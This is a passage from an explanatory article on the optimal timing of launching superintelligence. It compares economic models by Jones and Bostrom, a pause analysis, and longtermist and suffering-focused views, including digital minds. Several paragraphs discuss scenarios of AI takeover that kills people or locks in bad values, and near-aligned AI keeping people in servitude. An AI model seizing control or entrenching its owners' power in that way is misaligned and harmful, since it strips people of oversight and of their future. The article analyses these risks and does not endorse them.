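| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Unlimited consumption, with much more weight on the future | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7% existential risk, because people who already live well have little to gain from more. Longer life can justify a higher risk because, as Jones puts it, mortality improvements and existential risk are "in the same units", so a lower chance of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing, even if both give moral weight to the same people.

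Surprisingly, in the last row, caring more about the future makes society more cautious if AI only makes people richer, but much bolder if AI also extends life. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, and in his model later generations live longer too. In his example, a million people are born each year, so the population settles at 100 million if they live for 100 years on average and at 200 million if they live for 200. Over 10,000 years without discounting, a chance at the larger population is worth a nearly 50% risk of extinction.

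Longtermists are therefore not always more cautious than people who count only present lives. In Jones's second model, society must adopt the AI now or never, and a longtermist who gave it up would lose all its benefits for every later generation. The 39-year wait in the earlier example makes sense only because the benefits will still be available afterwards. Jones notes that delaying until safety research has lowered the risk may be best, even when the risk is already below his limits.

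Houlden's ‘The AI Dilemma’ (2024), a summary of the paper for effective altruists, tests a six-month pause that would cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually did slightly more harm than good, because people had to wait for faster growth. It helped only when well-being levelled off slowly and either the pause achieved the larger cut or the planner discounted the future very little. The possible gain was up to 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, against a possible loss of about 0.4%. Houlden warns against taking these figures literally.

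### Futures without extinction

In all these models, the launch ends in either success or everyone's death. Other outcomes can widen the disagreement between the two lines of reasoning, and several depend more on who controls superintelligence than on when it arrives.

The first is an AI that leaves people alive but permanently locks in bad or mediocre values. Suppose the 50% risk in the illustration above is the risk of AI takeover, but only half of takeovers kill everyone, and in the other half people still get the medicine and live comfortably for centuries. Someone who counts only present lives then faces a starting risk of death of 25% and should launch after about two years. A longtermist who thinks any takeover would ruin the future should still wait 39 years.

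A longer wait might do little to address MacAskill's worry that AI will obey owners who lock in bad values. Research that makes systems more obedient does not improve the owners' values. Waiting could even make matters worse, since Bostrom warns that a government enforcing a pause might build an apparatus of control that pushes the future toward totalitarianism. For longtermists, limiting how much power one company or government can gain from AI may therefore matter as much as the launch date. People who care only about the living may want such limits too.

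The two lines of reasoning also differ on digital minds, meaning AIs or simulated people with experiences of their own. Bostrom leaves them out as an "arcane" consideration, along with aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. On the total view, digital minds could make up most of the future's population, so how people treat them might matter more than anything that happens to humans. A total utilitarian might even regard human extinction as a small loss if flourishing digital minds took our place. Under the present-lives argument, that outcome is bad because it kills 8 billion people.

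On a person-affecting view, digital minds have no claim to be created, so their interests are no reason to hurry. Once they exist, however, even someone who cares only about existing individuals has to count them like anyone else. If developers built conscious AIs in the next few years, a rapid launch might create vast numbers of them before anyone knew what was good or bad for them.

For people who put preventing suffering first, extinction may not be the worst outcome. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that Bostrom had left out futures worse than death, such as one where powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servitude would make no economic sense once machines did every job better, although this would not stop someone who enjoyed cruelty. A third, who holds a suffering-focused view, agreed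 with Bostrom that civilisation was in poor shape but thought this made launching AI even less appealing.

Bostrom's first model can show how much such futures matter. Suppose that superintelligence might also give everyone 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good. If a bad year cancels out one good year, each percentage point of risk of this outcome counts as much as two points of extinction risk. If preventing a bad year matters ten times as much as gaining a good one, each point counts as much as 11 points of extinction risk. A 9% chance of such a future would then rule out launching, even with no risk of extinction.

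This affects which safety work looks most useful. An AI that ignores people would probably kill them, but one that is almost aligned might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering may therefore work more on avoiding near-misses, keeping sadistic people from controlling AI and protecting digital minds, and less on making sure humanity survives. This concern can extend to beings living thousands of years from now, but it applies just as well to people alive today.
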